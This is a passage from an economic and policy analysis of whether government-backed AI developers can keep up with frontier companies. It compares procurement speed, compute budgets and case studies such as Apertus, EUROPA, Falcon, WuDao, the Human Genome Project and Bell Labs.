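A government can compensate for a long wait by ordering more compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the wait is two years, the government would need to order 16 times the leader's current compute to match it, which would be very hard to justify to a finance ministry.

The slower growth rate may become the more realistic one. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's supply only triples, their combined share will rise from about 20% to 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling AI investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A slowdown would help slow buyers most, since their orders would lose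 less value while they waited.

### Faster routes, and what they cost in control

Some American agencies can use other-transaction agreements, which are contracts outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. NASA received this power in 1958, and the Pentagon and the Department of Energy have versions of it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, aims to award such agreements within 60 to 90 days. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award a production contract without another competition.

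Under these agreements, the agency has to bargain for rights that an ordinary contract would give it, such as inspecting the supplier's accounts or using inventions made with public money. Rival suppliers have fewer grounds for protest, which saves time but also weakens a check on bad deals. The agreements do not make Congress approve the money any sooner. In 2025 the Pentagon used them to buy AI services from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for up to $200 million each. That amount would have bought less than 3% of the hardware in Colossus.

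A partnership with a vendor can reduce the need for public money and speed up the purchase. When the U.S. Department of Energy announced Discovery, it also announced Lux, a smaller AMD machine at the same laboratory. It described Discovery as a competitive purchase and Lux as the first of a new kind of partnership, in which the government hosts the computer, the companies provide the machine and the capital, and the two sides share the computing power. According to MeriTalk, the department expects this model to cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. AMD planned to have Lux running in early 2026, about three years before Discovery.

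The form of contract explains only part of that difference, because Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on a later generation. But a partner that supplies its own machine doesn't have to wait for a tender or for Congress to approve the purchase price.

The department used a similar approach for Solstice, its largest AI machine, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a smaller machine called Equinox will have 10,000, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Nvidia says the partnership behind Solstice includes "industry investments and use cases", so companies will both help pay for the machine and use it.

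Sharing a machine works well for scientific computing, where hundreds of groups each need part of it for a few days. An AI developer may need most of a machine for weeks, and a partner entitled to half of it would either delay the training run or double its length. The partner may also have a say in which chips to install and when to replace them. It could supply the public developer's rivals too, as Oracle does by providing much of the computing for OpenAI's Stargate project.

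Private laboratories accept some of this too. Anthropic rents computing power from its competitors Google and xAI. A company can tolerate that if it can move between several suppliers, but a public developer with one partner at one site would have less bargaining power.

### How far public machines have fallen behind

Public bodies used to have the most powerful AI supercomputers. Oak Ridge's Summit ranked first in 2019, and its successor, Frontier, still led in June 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces how that changed, using a dataset of 500 machines that entered service between 2019 and early 2025. It includes machines that could support large-scale AI training and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one at the time.

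Companies' share of total computing performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading industry machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public ones by 1.9. The ratio between them therefore grew by a factor of about 1.42 a year, which compounds to nearly six over five years.

In March 2025 the best public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the best private one. Another five years at the same growth rates would reduce that share to about 4%. The rates are uncertain, though. The gap would double in five years at the ends of the 90% confidence ranges that favour public machines and grow twentyfold at the opposite ends, but both extremes are unlikely.

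The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. It probably covers governments better than companies, which often don't disclose their clusters, so the private lead may be larger than it appears. But the dataset records only who owns each machine, so it would not show a government's use of a rented private cluster.

Slow purchasing rules can't explain the whole shift, because governments had them when they led. Pilz and colleagues put more weight on investment. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus. Once companies could earn money from AI models, they began to buy on a scale that science budgets were never meant to match. A government could therefore have stayed much closer by spending more, even under its existing rules. But slow purchasing matters more now that machines go out of date faster.

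Newer figures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments share the remaining 29% with xAI, the smaller cloud companies and all of China. These figures count chips rather than supercomputers, so they don't continue the earlier series.

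Solstice would give the public side much more computing power. In Epoch AI's database, a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, so Solstice would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, more than Colossus had in March 2025. But by the time Solstice is running, companies will have newer machines. xAI plans about 1.4 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2. Solstice would have 18% of that, a slightly smaller share than the 22% El Capitan had of the first Colossus. Companies are also helping to pay for Solstice, while the government owns all of El Capitan.

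### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is trying to create large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories, with public and private money. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the plan in February 2025. By June, consortia had made more than 70 informal proposals. The EU then had to change the law that governs EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, and did so in January 2026. EuroHPC put the project out to tender on 30 July.

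The tender came almost 18 months after the speech. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a bid deadline of 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives 3 December for one group of sites and 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC granted the longer extension so that member states could finish their national budget procedures. That 12-week extension is nearly as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier.

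If construction starts in 2027 and the first sites open in mid-2028, as planned, the project will have taken about 40 months from announcement to use. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission has also scaled back its funding. It first seemed committed to a €20 billion fund. It now plans for about €5 billion from the EU, another €5 billion from member states and €20 billion from private investors. The EU can commit only €1 billion under its current budget. The rest depends on the next long-term budget, and an official asked about it said, "We cannot pre-empt the decisions".

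The smaller first instalment also means fewer chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of at least 100,000 chips per site, about four times as many as the largest EU data centres have today. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, however, sites can start with fewer. Up to four smaller sites must begin with as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, which is around 25,000 by Stan's ratio, and up to three larger sites with about twice that. Capacity rises to three times that of the existing centre at the smaller sites, and four times at the larger ones, only in a second phase that depends mostly on the next EU budget.

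At the minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have about 250,000 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU is promising to buy time on the machines rather than the machines themselves. That time would be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. If the public share of time equals its share of the cost, governments could use about 85,000 chips at first and 200,000 later, spread over seven sites and many users. Leicht's plan for a frontier developer needs about 3 million chips.

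The consortia pay the running costs and must find customers for the remaining capacity. Open Future notes that these can include large foreign cloud companies, which may keep control of their share of the capacity, and that the EU's sovereignty conditions may not cover their services. European demand may be too small to fill the sites without them. A public developer could therefore share a site with the companies whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce, and have no right to take over their chips when it needed a bigger training run.

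The arrangement helps a developer with little money, because private investors pay for construction and public buyers pay only for the time they use. If a European public developer needed 50,000 chips for three months, it could in principle pool several governments' hours at one site, though the tender doesn't give it first claim on those hours.

### The Genesis Mission

The American government's largest AI effort moved faster. President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, and by July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies. But some of the mission's computing comes from machines that the Department of Energy had announced before the order, including Lux and Discovery, with AMD, and Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle. The mission is therefore weak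 evidence that the government can buy large clusters within months of deciding to.

The mission's purpose is to use AI for science, not to build a general frontier model. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and its projects include finding the causes of chronic disease, designing materials, running automated laboratories and planning the electricity grid. A U.S. Department of Energy presentation describes one $293 million round of grants, with $500,000 to $750,000 for small teams over nine months and $6 million to $15 million for larger teams over three years. The largest award would pay for only a few hours of Anthropic's lease on Colossus.

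Participants can use private companies' general models. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from its partners, including computing credits and access to their AI models. Relying on companies for general models fits Lockwood's advice that governments should stick to scientific computing. A ministry that wanted its own frontier model could reuse the mission's buildings, contracts and partners, but it would have to take machine time away from the scientists or buy more.

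Sanders and Schneier put AI spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at $650 billion. The last column of the table converts each amount into days or weeks of that spending.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Equivalent at the four companies' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | Over $5 billion | Several years for the larger awards | 3 days |
| Gigafactories, public money | About €10 billion | Six and a half years | About a week |
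| Gigafactories, public and private | About €30 billion | Six and a half years | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's compute bill | $50 billion | 2026 | 4 weeks |

These sums are not directly comparable. Much of the companies' spending serves customers, part of OpenAI's bill goes to those same companies, and the Genesis commitments include research grants. But correcting for these differences could not plausibly bring either public programme near the scale of one leading private laboratory. Governments could afford much more, since $50 billion is less than 1% of what the US federal government spends in a year. They have chosen not to spend it, which is a separate obstacle from being unable to buy quickly.

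### Revenue against yearly appropriations

Private laboratories can spend more as soon as they have the money or can borrow it. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. An agency whose model suddenly became popular might wait a year and a half for a bigger budget. In the meantime, it would have to turn users away or take chips from its researchers.

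A legislature can reduce this disadvantage by approving several years of funding at once. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for subsidies to semiconductor factories, so the Commerce Department didn't need to go back to Congress each year. The department still didn't finalize its largest awards, to TSMC and Intel, until November 2024. Officials spent much of that time choosing projects and negotiating terms. A public developer that bought standard chips would have less to negotiate, but the example suggests that advance funding alone is not enough to ensure quick purchases.

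A corporation like TVA could borrow against future sales. But Congress caps TVA's debt at $30 billion, and OpenAI expects to spend more than that on compute this year. An AI developer would need a much higher cap or money from shareholders. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, before it had a commercial satellite in orbit. Investors might finance an AI developer the same way if its charter let them earn enough, but they would expect a say in how fast it released its products.

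Public money doesn't depend on investors' confidence, an advantage that is easy to miss in a comparison with 2026. The big cloud companies now put most of their operating profits into AI, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this investment will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If private investment fell, chips and data-centre space would become cheaper and easier to get, and a public developer with five years of guaranteed funding could buy while its rivals were cutting back. But it would need to be free to carry money over from year to year and spend it when prices fell, and legislatures seldom give agencies that freedom.

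### Whether compute is the binding limit

More chips would not necessarily put a public developer at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He says public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

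A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within reach of machines that governments own or are planning. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training uses 40% of a cluster's theoretical performance. At that rate, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Machine | Size in H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
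|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 66 days |
| Public third of one larger gigafactory, first phase | About 42,000 | 68 days |
| Solstice | 250,000 | 12 days |
| All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | Less than 2 days |

The gigafactory row assumes Blackwell-class chips. El Capitan's row is the most optimistic, since the United States built it mainly for nuclear-weapons work, and its AMD chips would need different software from the Nvidia chips that most laboratories use. Even so, the American government has owned enough hardware for such a run since 2024, though it doesn't have the methods, the data or an experienced team.

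The final run would not cost much by the standards of these programmes either. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If its capacity averaged one million, each H100 equivalent cost about $16,000 for the year. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $130 million, or $170 million after this year's rise in rental prices. The Genesis commitments would cover around 30 such runs.

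How much compute a developer needs depends on its methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate, a public developer with the same chips as Anthropic but methods a year out of date would need about six times as much compute to train an equally good model. With methods two years old, it would need about 36 times as much. Buying more chips could make up for a small gap in methods, but would quickly become far too expensive as the gap widened.

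Moonshot's record supports this. China had about 15% of the AI supercomputing in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2025, compared with 75% for the United States, and American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies. Moonshot was still only about three months behind the best public model in December 2026. It may have saved some compute by distilling stronger American models, which a public developer could do only if its government and the American companies allowed it.

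Kaplan also thinks compute may still be "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and most experiments need chips. The 10²⁶ figure covers the compute for training a model once the laboratory knows how, but not for the earlier trial runs, abandoned designs and tests, which may need far more compute than the final model.

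The amount of compute a public developer needs depends on how much it has to discover for itself. A fast follower can copy published methods and start from open-weight models, so the machines in the table would probably be enough if its researchers had reliable access. A national project that aims to lead has to make the discoveries first, and would need research compute on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's for years before anyone could judge the result. Slow purchasing would delay its experiments as well as its final model. It would also make hiring harder, since researchers who have to wait for chips have a good reason to join a laboratory with more of them.

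## What public AI developers and earlier public research efforts have achieved

Governments have backed several developers of large language models, and none of their models is at the frontier today. But most of these projects never aimed at the frontier or had far too little compute to reach it. A fair test of whether a public developer can keep up requires one that tried to match the best models and spent roughly as much as the companies building them. Only the developers of WuDao in Beijing and Falcon in Abu Dhabi come close to meeting both conditions, and they built their models in 2021 and 2023, when a frontier model cost much less than it does now.

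### Apertus, which was not meant to compete

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Its weights, code and training data are all public, which is rare even among models that anyone can download. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement of version 1.5 that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS (2026)).

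The larger version has 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, reports that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million hours of chip time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. That time would have cost about $11 million at the price OpenAI paid for computing in 2025. All of OpenAI's chips together could have supplied the same chip time in three and a half hours.

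Federico Magnolfi estimates in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Magnolfi is an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus in its work for clients. His estimate is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but his firm likes the model and has no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

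Compute can account for much of that lag. Suppose the best models of the time took 10²⁶ operations, the figure Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most Claude models of 2026. Apertus used about a fifteenth of that. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they make up a fifteenfold gap in about 18 months. A team with the best methods and Apertus's compute should have been at most that far behind. The other six months or more would have to come from weaker methods or from the project's own rules.

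*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026 version) reports that the model was trained only on openly available data, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The team also removed material from any website whose owner had asked AI developers to stay away, even if they had collected it before the request. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that giving up some data in this way has "consequences on performance and general capabilities". A public developer might find such rules harder to avoid than civil-service pay limits, since few governments would want to explain why their own model was trained without regard to copyright.

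Inexperience also caused delays. Alps was built for science, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers had to fix storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network between chips before Alps could train a model this large. Much of that work will not have to be repeated.

Version 1.5 of Apertus came out on 24 July 2026. It can handle images and audio, and it reasons better than the previous version. The team made it by training the existing models further, which took about 2 million chip-hours, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

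Advocates of public AI predict that institutions will use a weaker model because it is open. Apertus is a decent test of that prediction, though it provides little evidence about whether a public developer could reach the frontier. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus, and its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 other organisations that have deployed the model and more than a hundred adapted versions. But the Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool for citizens and has not used it for any client, because too many of its answers went beyond the sources it had been given. So some public bodies will accept a lag of this size for translation, where the model is good and the documents are sensitive, but there is much less evidence that they will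 accept it for general work.

Two other European projects have similarly modest aims, so their distance from the frontier is not evidence of failure. The EU-supported OpenEuroLLM has trained a 9-billion-parameter model, and *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes a 32-billion-parameter run. The German model Soofi S is meant for industry, and its technical lead says in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* that it is not "yet another general-purpose chatbot".

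### EUROPA, which aims high on a small allowance

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge aims at the frontier. In its call for proposals of 13 February, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission asked for a model that would beat the best existing systems at a variety of tasks. The model had to be equivalent in scale to at least 400 billion parameters. The rules required open weights and leadership by a private company with experience of models above 100 billion parameters (Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026)).

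The winner, announced on 19 June, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the European Commission promises an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that the model will have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027, and that the consortium includes two institutes of Germany's public Fraunhofer Society.

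The prize is computing time, up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. The Commission mentions no cash in its two announcements. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure* lists 30,324 graphics chips in operation and 27,104 more on the way. If all of them were running, 2.5% would be about 1,400 chips.

Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many EuroHPC chips are slower than an H100, but even if all of them were as fast, Prometheus could do EUROPA's year of computing in about 16 hours. EuroHPC expects its new machines to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold (EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026)). If they had all been ready when the year began, and EUROPA's computing had grown in proportion, Prometheus would have needed three or four days to match it.

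Domyn (2026) calls EUROPA's award one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. That is probably true, but such allocations have grown slowly. In May 2024 a Fraunhofer project received 8.8 million hours on H100 chips (Fraunhofer IAIS, *Breakthrough for generative AI research in Germany and Europe*, 2024). EUROPA's award is 6.6 million chip-hours counting only the machines already running, and up to 12.6 million including those on the way. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year over much of that time.

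If used perfectly, the award would allow a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly three times Apertus's training compute but less than a fifth of 10²⁶. The consortium could train a respectable model with it, but would have no compute left for the experiments that produce better methods.

Domyn has raised about $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, for a supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). That is roughly ten times the compute the EU is giving it, and enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days. If EUROPA turns out well, much of the credit may belong to Domyn's lenders. In that case, its success would be weak evidence for public developers and stronger evidence for Leicht's view that governments should pay a company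 and leave it alone.

A 400-billion-parameter minimum is also a strange way to define a frontier model, because size doesn't measure what a model can do, though it is easy to specify in a call for tenders. Domyn had already built a model with 355 billion parameters (heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*), and it compares its larger system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rival models from mid-2024.

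METR's measurements suggest that AI is still improving. At the recent pace, a model released in mid-2027 that matched the best of mid-2026 would handle tasks only a tenth as long as those the frontier model could handle by then. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, thinks AI has plateaued (VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). If he were right, EUROPA would not need to hurry, because the model it had to match would still be the best when it finished.

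SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, has set a target as ambitious as the EU's. In July it chose ten teams to build laboratories that can compete with the United States and China over the coming decade (SPRIND 2026). The programme has €125 million in total and a maximum of €26.5 million per team, which would employ nine or ten people for a year at the average pay in Leicht's plan. The teams may find something the big laboratories have missed, and SPRIND is presumably funding ten of them to improve those odds. If they all fail, we will learn only that up to €26.5 million per team was not enough.

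### Falcon and WuDao, which came closer

Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon models are the best evidence that a public developer can get near the frontier. Falcon 40B topped the main public ranking of open models in the spring of 2023. In September the institute released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words) with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. The team's technical paper ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large.

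Outside testers were slightly less impressed with Falcon 180B, mostly placing it between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4. GPT-4 had come out in March, so Falcon 180B was about six months behind the best publicly available model when it launched. The best American open-weight model is about as far behind today.

Training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The 7 million chip-hours would have cost between $10 million and $30 million at Amazon's prices, depending on the discount. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Abu Dhabi therefore got within six months of the leader for much less money.

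The institute avoided most of the delays that sceptics expect. It could pay well and recruit abroad, and several of the researchers who built Falcon came from a French start-up. It rented its chips from Amazon instead of building a supercomputer. No elected legislature voted on its budget. This suggests that a public developer can move fast if a government gives it a company's freedoms, though a democracy would find some of those freedoms harder to grant.

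Falcon's early success did not last. Three of the French group left in 2023 to found a company, Adaptive ML. The institute turned to small models that can run on modest hardware, and the largest model in the Falcon 3 family, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters. This was partly a sensible choice, since Falcon 180B was so large that few people could afford to run it. But as a result, we cannot tell from Falcon whether the institute could have kept up with frontier models that cost ten or a hundred times as much.

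Abu Dhabi had plenty of money. Its state-backed investors have put billions into American AI companies, and the Emirati company G42 is building a data centre for OpenAI there. Epoch AI expected the first part to open in December 2026 with the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, nearly 200 times the computing power that trained Falcon 180B. Abu Dhabi's government had come within six months of the frontier with its own model, but decided it would rather own part of the leading companies and host their computers.

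The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that the city government and China's science ministry set up in 2018, had an earlier success with WuDao 2.0, which it presented in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it used only some of them for each word, so the comparison overstates its advantage. The academy reported that the model beat the best existing systems on nine benchmarks, but few outsiders could test it. If the model only matched GPT-3, the academy was about a year behind OpenAI.

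The academy's reputation outlasted WuDao. In April 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, named it as one of three organisations at the very front of AI, alongside Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. He probably overrated the academy, and he had an interest in making the Chinese competition look close. By then the academy's best-known researchers were building companies.

At least three of WuDao's leading researchers helped to start private laboratories. Tang Jie, who led the project, had co-founded Zhipu in 2019 with colleagues from Tsinghua University. Liu Zhiyuan, who ran one of WuDao's language teams, co-founded ModelBest in 2022. Yang Zhilin, who worked on another, founded Moonshot in 2023, and Alibaba and other investors put about $1 billion into it in early 2024. A full count would be difficult because most of the roughly 100 people on WuDao were professors and students who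 kept their university posts throughout. For them, moving to private work mostly meant taking their research to whoever would pay for the next model, rather than resigning from a public laboratory.

The academy has since concentrated on open-source tools, tests for other developers' models, and robotics. This fits the sceptics' prediction that good researchers will leave a public body. The departures were not a loss to China, though, since Moonshot is now the closest to the frontier outside the leading American companies. The academy trained the founders of three AI companies, which makes it good value for a government that mainly wants a strong national industry. But it has failed as a way to keep a developer whose safety duties the government can set by law, because its best people now work where those duties don't apply.

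| Project | Public support | Training compute, operations | Aim | Lag at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0, June 2021 | Grants from Beijing and the science ministry | No reliable figure | Surpass GPT-3 | About a year if it matched GPT-3 |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Institute's state budget; $10–30 million of rented chips | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Lead the open models and approach the best closed ones | About 6 months |
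| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | About 20 million francs for the wider Swiss AI Initiative, plus time on Alps | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | An open, lawful, multilingual model | About 2 years, by one user's estimate |
| EUROPA, due in 2027 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year; no cash announced | At most 1.8 × 10²⁵ from the award | Outperform the best models on some tasks | Not yet released |

The lags come from different tests, so they shouldn't be compared with one-month precision. The compute column is more informative. Apertus came two years after Falcon 180B and used less than twice as much compute, while OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. No public developer has yet had the resources of a frontier laboratory, so whether one with those resources could keep up is untested.

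### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

No public AI developer has competed with the leaders on equal terms, so the evidence has to come from older cases. The Human Genome Project shows how a private rival can affect a public research body. The United States began the project in 1990, and laboratories in Britain and four other countries joined. The plan was to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

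| Date of the plan | Target for a rough draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Venter's announcement clearly affected the public project. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for most of the British work, roughly doubled its support. In less than a year the project moved its target completion date two years earlier and added a rough draft to its plans. It announced that draft jointly with Celera at the White House.

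Some of this would have happened without Celera. New machines made sequencing much faster, and Perkin-Elmer sold them to the public laboratories as well as supplying Celera, its own company. Two of the public project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a faster plan at the end of 1994, but their funders had hesitated. Celera's main contribution was to end that hesitation by giving the funders a competitor to keep up with.

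This is evidence that officials don't always choose delay. When a competitor made their delays visible and embarrassing, the same agencies found money quickly and took more technical risk. A public AI developer would have such competitors from the start.

But the public laboratories gained part of their speed by accepting a lower standard. Their 2000 draft had many gaps and errors, which they spent nearly three more years correcting. A gap in a published genome sequence hurts nobody, and a later version can fill it, but an AI developer that skipped safety tests to match a rival could not count on repairing the damage. If rivalry speeds up a public developer mainly by making it relax its duties, the government loses its reason for wanting a public developer.

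The sums were also small enough for governments to respond. The draft genome cost about $300 million worldwide, roughly what Celera had planned to spend, and the agencies could cover most of that from their existing budgets. In AI, one leading company spends more than a hundred times as much on compute in a year. A public developer embarrassed at being behind could still have to wait for its legislature to approve the money to catch up.

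The Human Genome Project also competed by publishing its data. In 1996 its members had agreed in Bermuda to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours. Celera planned to make money by selling database subscriptions and patenting some genes, but the free alternative improved every day. In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for raw human genome data to be free to all scientists, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. Venter left in early 2002, as the company turned to drug development. In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and gave its human data to the public database.

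Open publication ruined Celera's business, but it also helped the company, at least at first. It may well have let Celera sequence the genome sooner. Celera could download the public data, while the public laboratories could not freely use Celera's. Its published genome combined about fivefold coverage from its own sequencing with nearly threefold coverage from the public project. The two sides argued for years about whether Celera could have finished without the public data.

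The public Human Genome Project also had value beyond its race with Celera. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera sequenced first, and for a time restricted through licences, led to 20–30% less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. This is a good argument for the kind of public AI that Tan and colleagues want, even if a private developer gets there first.

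A public AI developer could try to reduce the value of private models by releasing its own weights, much as the public human genome sequence reduced the value of Celera's database. Open-weight models already push down the price of older capabilities. But the human genome is a fixed target, so once a good copy was public, nobody could sell a better one the next year. An AI company whose current model loses its value to a free one can train a better one, and the best customers will follow it. Free release would therefore hurt a private leader badly only if the public developer stayed close behind. The leader could also use everything the public developer published, as could anyone with worse intentions.

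### Bell Labs

People who argue for a utility-regulated AI developer often cite Bell Labs, because it led its field from inside a regulated monopoly. AT&T founded it in 1925. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and also developed information theory, the first practical solar cell and the Unix operating system.

The telephone monopoly provided steady funding for this research. AT&T's local companies paid the parent a fee for research and other central services, and from the late 1920s the fee was mostly between 1% and 2.5% of their revenue. The price of equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm covered most of the development work. Regulators usually allowed these costs to be counted in telephone rates, so nearly every household with a telephone paid a little towards research. Managers could wait ten or twenty years for a result because no competitor could take those customers. AT&T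 also ran the whole network, so it could use almost anything that made the network cheaper or better.

Regulated rates cannot fully explain Bell Labs' success. American electricity companies also had regulated rates and local monopolies, but did very little research. Europe's state telephone monopolies ran laboratories, some of them good, but none had a record like Bell's. IBM built a great research laboratory on its dominance of the computer market, without any regulator setting its prices. The common factor in the successful cases seems to be a large, secure income in a business full of hard technical problems, and managers who wanted to spend some of that income on science. Rate regulation made AT&T's income more secure but didn't require the company to spend it on science. Military contracts also paid for a good part of Bell Labs' work during and after the Second World War.

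The lack of rivals explains more about what happened to the inventions, which AT&T was often slow to use. Its engineers outlined a cellular telephone network in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. The federal regulator caused much of that delay by taking years to decide who could use the radio frequencies. AT&T's market was protected, so it lost no customers through its own delays or the regulator's.

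AT&T did have rivals in semiconductors, because it licensed the transistor and lost researchers to other firms. From 1952, while the government was suing it for abusing its monopoly, it offered transistor licences at $25,000 each. The 1956 settlement required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of most other businesses. Gordon Teal left for Texas Instruments, which was selling silicon transistors by 1954, and William Shockley moved to California to start his own company. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which was founded by former employees of Shockley's, invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. Within about twelve years of inventing the transistor, Bell Labs had lost the lead in its most important use.

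Frey's account of bureaucracies and start-ups fits the integrated circuit well, but it would not have predicted the transistor, which came from a large, centrally managed organisation. The integrated circuit is the closer match for a public AI developer, because the developer's rivals already exist and can hire its staff.

The financing would be harder to copy. A regulator can let a monopoly charge customers for research because they have nowhere else to go. If a utility-regulated AI developer raised prices to pay for research, its customers could move to Google or download Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless the government closed the market to both. A Bell-sized fee also wouldn't go far. Telephone research was cheap compared with the telephone business, but a frontier AI company spends much of what it earns from its current model on developing the next one. In early 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue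 was $30 billion, so a 2.5% fee would have raised $750 million a year, enough for about eleven days of compute at the rate it was spending by the second quarter.

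## Whether a lag closes or grows once it has opened

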